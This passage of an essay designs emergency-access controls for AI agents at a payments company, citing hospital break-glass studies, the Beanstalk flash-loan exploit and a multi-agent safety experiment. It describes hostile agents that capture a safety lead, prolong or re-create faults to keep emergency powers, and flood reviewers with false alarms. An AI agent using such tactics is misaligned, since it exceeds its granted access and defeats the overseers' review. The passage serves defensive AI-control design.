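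These figures don't show that most users were prying. Only 5% of respondents gave no lawful reason, and many said the patient had consented, which can make access lawful without an emergency. The regulator also chose some organisations because they used the override heavily. The larger problem is that most organisations didn't know how their staff used it, so they would have had trouble noticing abuse.

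Self-granted access can become routine. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's access logs and concluded that staff used the exception mechanism too often for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and so many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases, that nobody could feasibly audit it for misuse. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cite Norwegian figures in which about 45% of users had granted themselves access and opened the records of roughly half of 100,000 patients.

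Something similar happens with hospital medicine cabinets that normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that nurses often override the check when nothing is urgent, partly because of queues at the cabinet and confusion about when an override is allowed.

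### What routine use does to a review

Suppose the payments company issues ten emergency grants to honest agents in a month and one to a hostile agent. Its reviewer has 20 hours a month and spends half an hour on each grant, so she can examine 40 and will see all 11. If the agents also use emergency grants for 200 routine jobs, there are 211 to review. If she picks 40 at random, the chance that she examines the hostile one falls to 19%. She may also examine it less carefully, because nearly everything else she sees is harmless.

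The company should treat routine use of emergency powers as a sign that its normal permissions are too narrow. If the deployment agent needs an emergency grant every night to restart a server, the company should give it ordinary permission to do so. Rostad and Edsberg found that the few informative reasons in the hospital's log were a useful starting point for such changes.

A program can also help decide which cases to examine first. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) describes a method that compares each employee's use of break-glass access at a large Dutch hospital with that of colleagues. The hospital's experts found the comparisons useful, but this does not show how many abuses the method would catch. The payments company has only one agent of each kind, so it would have to compare an agent's behaviour with its own past or with simulated incidents.

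Break-glass access is also a poor model for controlling production systems because it mostly lets people read records. Reading a record can violate a patient's privacy, but it doesn't change the treatment. The database agent is asking to change a system that handles money, and a review the next morning can't recover payments already lost. The company can let agents declare their own emergencies for read-only diagnostic queries, but it should require a separate declaration before an agent changes anything.

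### How a loan captured an emergency procedure

In April 2022 a thief took about $77 million from Beanstalk by meeting the conditions of its emergency procedure. Beanstalk, a project on the Ethereum blockchain, issued its own digital currency. Its users deposited assets in a shared fund and received voting power in return. They voted on changes to the program that controlled the fund, and the program carried out approved changes automatically.

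Changes normally went through a longer process, but according to the security firm Halborn, an emergency function allowed a change after 24 hours if two-thirds of the voting power supported it. The attacker filed a proposal to transfer the fund's assets and waited a day. Merkle Science's *Hack Track* also describes this wait, and reports that Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, found that the emergency function let the attacker skip the usual process.

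The attacker then took out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. The lender therefore doesn't need to trust the borrower, and the loan can be very large. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts this one at over a billion dollars. In a single transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, gained more than two-thirds of the voting power, used the emergency function to approve the proposal, received the fund's assets and repaid the loan. This worked because the program counted voting power at the moment of the vote, even though the attacker had held almost none just before.

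Two days later, the developers at Beanstalk Farms confirmed in *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) that the thief had used a flash loan against the voting system on 17 April. They put the stolen assets, excluding Beanstalk's own currency, at $77 million. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* estimates the total loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million, which explains why reports give such different sums. In a summary quoted by The Paypers, the developers acknowledged that their vote count had no protection against flash loans. It is less clear why nobody caught the flaw. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, Omniscia reported that the code in use differed from the code it had audited, but the developers disputed its account.

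The theft shows that an attacker can capture an emergency procedure just by meeting its formal conditions, if those conditions are easier to meet than the designers thought. The attacker didn't claim any expertise and didn't have to persuade anyone.

Two of Beanstalk's weaknesses could also occur in the payments service. Votes gained at the last moment counted in full, so the payments company should use the list of voters and the voting weights from before the anomaly. The emergency vote could also approve anything, including a transfer of the whole fund. A ceiling would have prevented that transfer even after the attacker had won the vote. The 24-hour delay didn't help because nobody used it to stop the proposal. A waiting period before a grant would protect the payments company only if someone checked the claim during it.

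### Does a named safety lead become the new target?

Someone has to notice when a grant of emergency powers should end, but in a group of agents, each may leave this to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of one manager and eight programming agents. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs, and no program could meet both. They measured safety by the share of sepsis patients the program caught.

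Teams generally did worse than a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of patients caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's, but with Sonnet 4.6 the gap was only about 1 point. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix problems outside their own part.

In one version, the manager made one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. Across the five models, the share of patients caught rose 26 percentage points above the ordinary team's. Adding a written safety document for all the agents raised the gain to 32 points. About three-quarters of that programmer's effect was statistically associated with more testing and with finding and fixing more problems. Neither telling every agent that it was personally responsible for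 safety nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap.

The lead alone had inconsistent effects on two of the five models and on a second task, recommending news articles. All the models came from Anthropic. More importantly for the payments company, all the agents were cooperative, so the experiment did not test what happens if an attacker takes over the lead.

A permanent lead with authority over every file would be an obvious target. An attacker who controlled it would already have the access that the database agent is asking for, without needing an anomaly or an expertise claim. The company can reduce this danger by letting the lead test the service, pause a repair and end a grant, but never hold a grant itself. An attacker who took over the lead could then delay a real expert's repair but not take control of production.

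This restriction could also remove some of the benefit, because the lead in the experiment was able to fix problems itself. When the programmers had to report safety concerns to the manager, which couldn't edit files, the gap remained. That version also relied on the programmers to notice the problems, so it doesn't show whether a lead that looks for problems but can't fix them would do better. The company would have to test this on its own agents.

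The system could also choose a lead at random for each incident from the four agents other than the claimant, so that an attacker doesn't know in advance which agent to take over. But an attacker that controls the claimant and one of those four has a 68% chance of getting the lead at least once in four incidents, and it can create anomalies to get more attempts. Every grant of emergency powers should therefore expire after a set time, even if the lead does nothing.

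### A grant that expires during a repair

The Australian Digital Health Agency limits emergency access to a patient's record to five days. Ending access while a doctor is reading doesn't harm the record, but ending it partway through a repair can leave a system worse off than no repair would. Suppose the database agent is installing a new setting on 20 servers, one at a time, and its grant ends after 12. If the old and new settings don't work together, stopping there could cause more failures.

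A rule that lets an agent finish any repair it has started sets no real time limit, because a hostile agent would always be in the middle of one. The company can instead set one deadline for starting a step and a later one for finishing it. After 14:17 the database agent may not begin work on another server, and it has the last three minutes to complete or undo the current one. Before each step, a separate program saves the old setting and can restore it without the agent's help. Preuveneers and Joosen trace a similar idea to Povey, who proposed letting users exceed their permissions if the system could reverse the effects.

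Before the repair, the company also has to check that the service can run with some servers on the old setting and some on the new. If it can't, the repair should begin only if there is enough time to finish it or undo it completely. Near the end of a grant, the agent should get the engineer's approval before starting any step that can't be reversed.

### An agent that prolongs the fault

An agent that loses its emergency powers when a fault is fixed has a reason not to fix it. It might repair 19 servers and leave one failing, or cause the fault again a minute before its powers expire. An honest agent facing a difficult repair could produce the same pattern, so the company should treat a persistent fault as evidence of bad intent, but not as proof.

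In the example, 270 true claims and 17 false ones passed both the banks' counts and the test of knowledge, so a claimant that passed both had a 0.941 chance of being right. Suppose true experts repair the fault before the grant expires 80% of the time and false ones 10%. The fault would then remain at 14:20 for 54 of the true claims and about 15 of the false ones, and the chance that the claimant is right would fall to 0.779. This is below the 0.909 needed for a handover without a ceiling, so automatic renewal would lose money on average, even though the original grant was a good decision.

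Renewing the emergency powers is also less useful than granting them was, because the engineer has joined and can direct the repair. The engineer should ask for evidence that was not available at 14:06, such as a server that now works and would not have recovered by itself. Another agent can take over the repair using the recorder's log. If the failures stop soon after the database agent loses access, the company should find out whether the agent was causing them.

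A hostile agent may instead repair the fault on time and cause a new one an hour later to get another 14 minutes of emergency powers. Emergency time therefore needs a monthly limit, as damage does, and the company can also require the engineer's approval for a second grant on the same day. Neither measure stops a theft that takes two minutes, so the ceiling still has to prevent that.

### False alarms that exhaust the reviewers

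An attacker can also try to overload the people who review grants. It could create 100 anomalies in a month that also has ten genuine ones. If each leads to a grant, the reviewer has 110 cases but time for only 40. Requiring the banks' counts to confirm each emergency removes the 85 cases without a real fault and leaves 25, which she can manage. But if the attacker causes 50 real faults, she has 60 cases and falls behind again.

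Closing the extra cases unread would reward the attacker. The company could stop issuing grants until the reviewer catches up, but then the attacker can deny it the help of real experts. Refusing ten real experts costs $500,000 in lost gains, as much as one bad handover without a ceiling. Lowering the ceiling while the backlog lasts is less drastic, because agents can still make small, easily undone repairs. The reviewer should start with grants under which an agent took an irreversible action, then pick from the rest at random so that an attacker can't predict which she will skip.

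The Australian agency's unanswered letters suggest another rule, that an agent can't hold a new grant until someone has closed the review of its last one. The holder should have no power over the reviewer's access or ratings, because reviewers in Ma and colleagues' simulated outage checked less when the person making the claim had that power over them.

The company should not punish an agent simply for raising an alarm that turns out to be false. Sailors on an aircraft carrier can stop flight operations without a penalty for being wrong, and a company that penalised every mistaken warning would hear about fewer real faults. It can make warnings easy to raise because a warning gives an agent no new powers. If one agent's warnings are usually wrong, the company can require a second source before it wakes the engineer, while still recording every warning.
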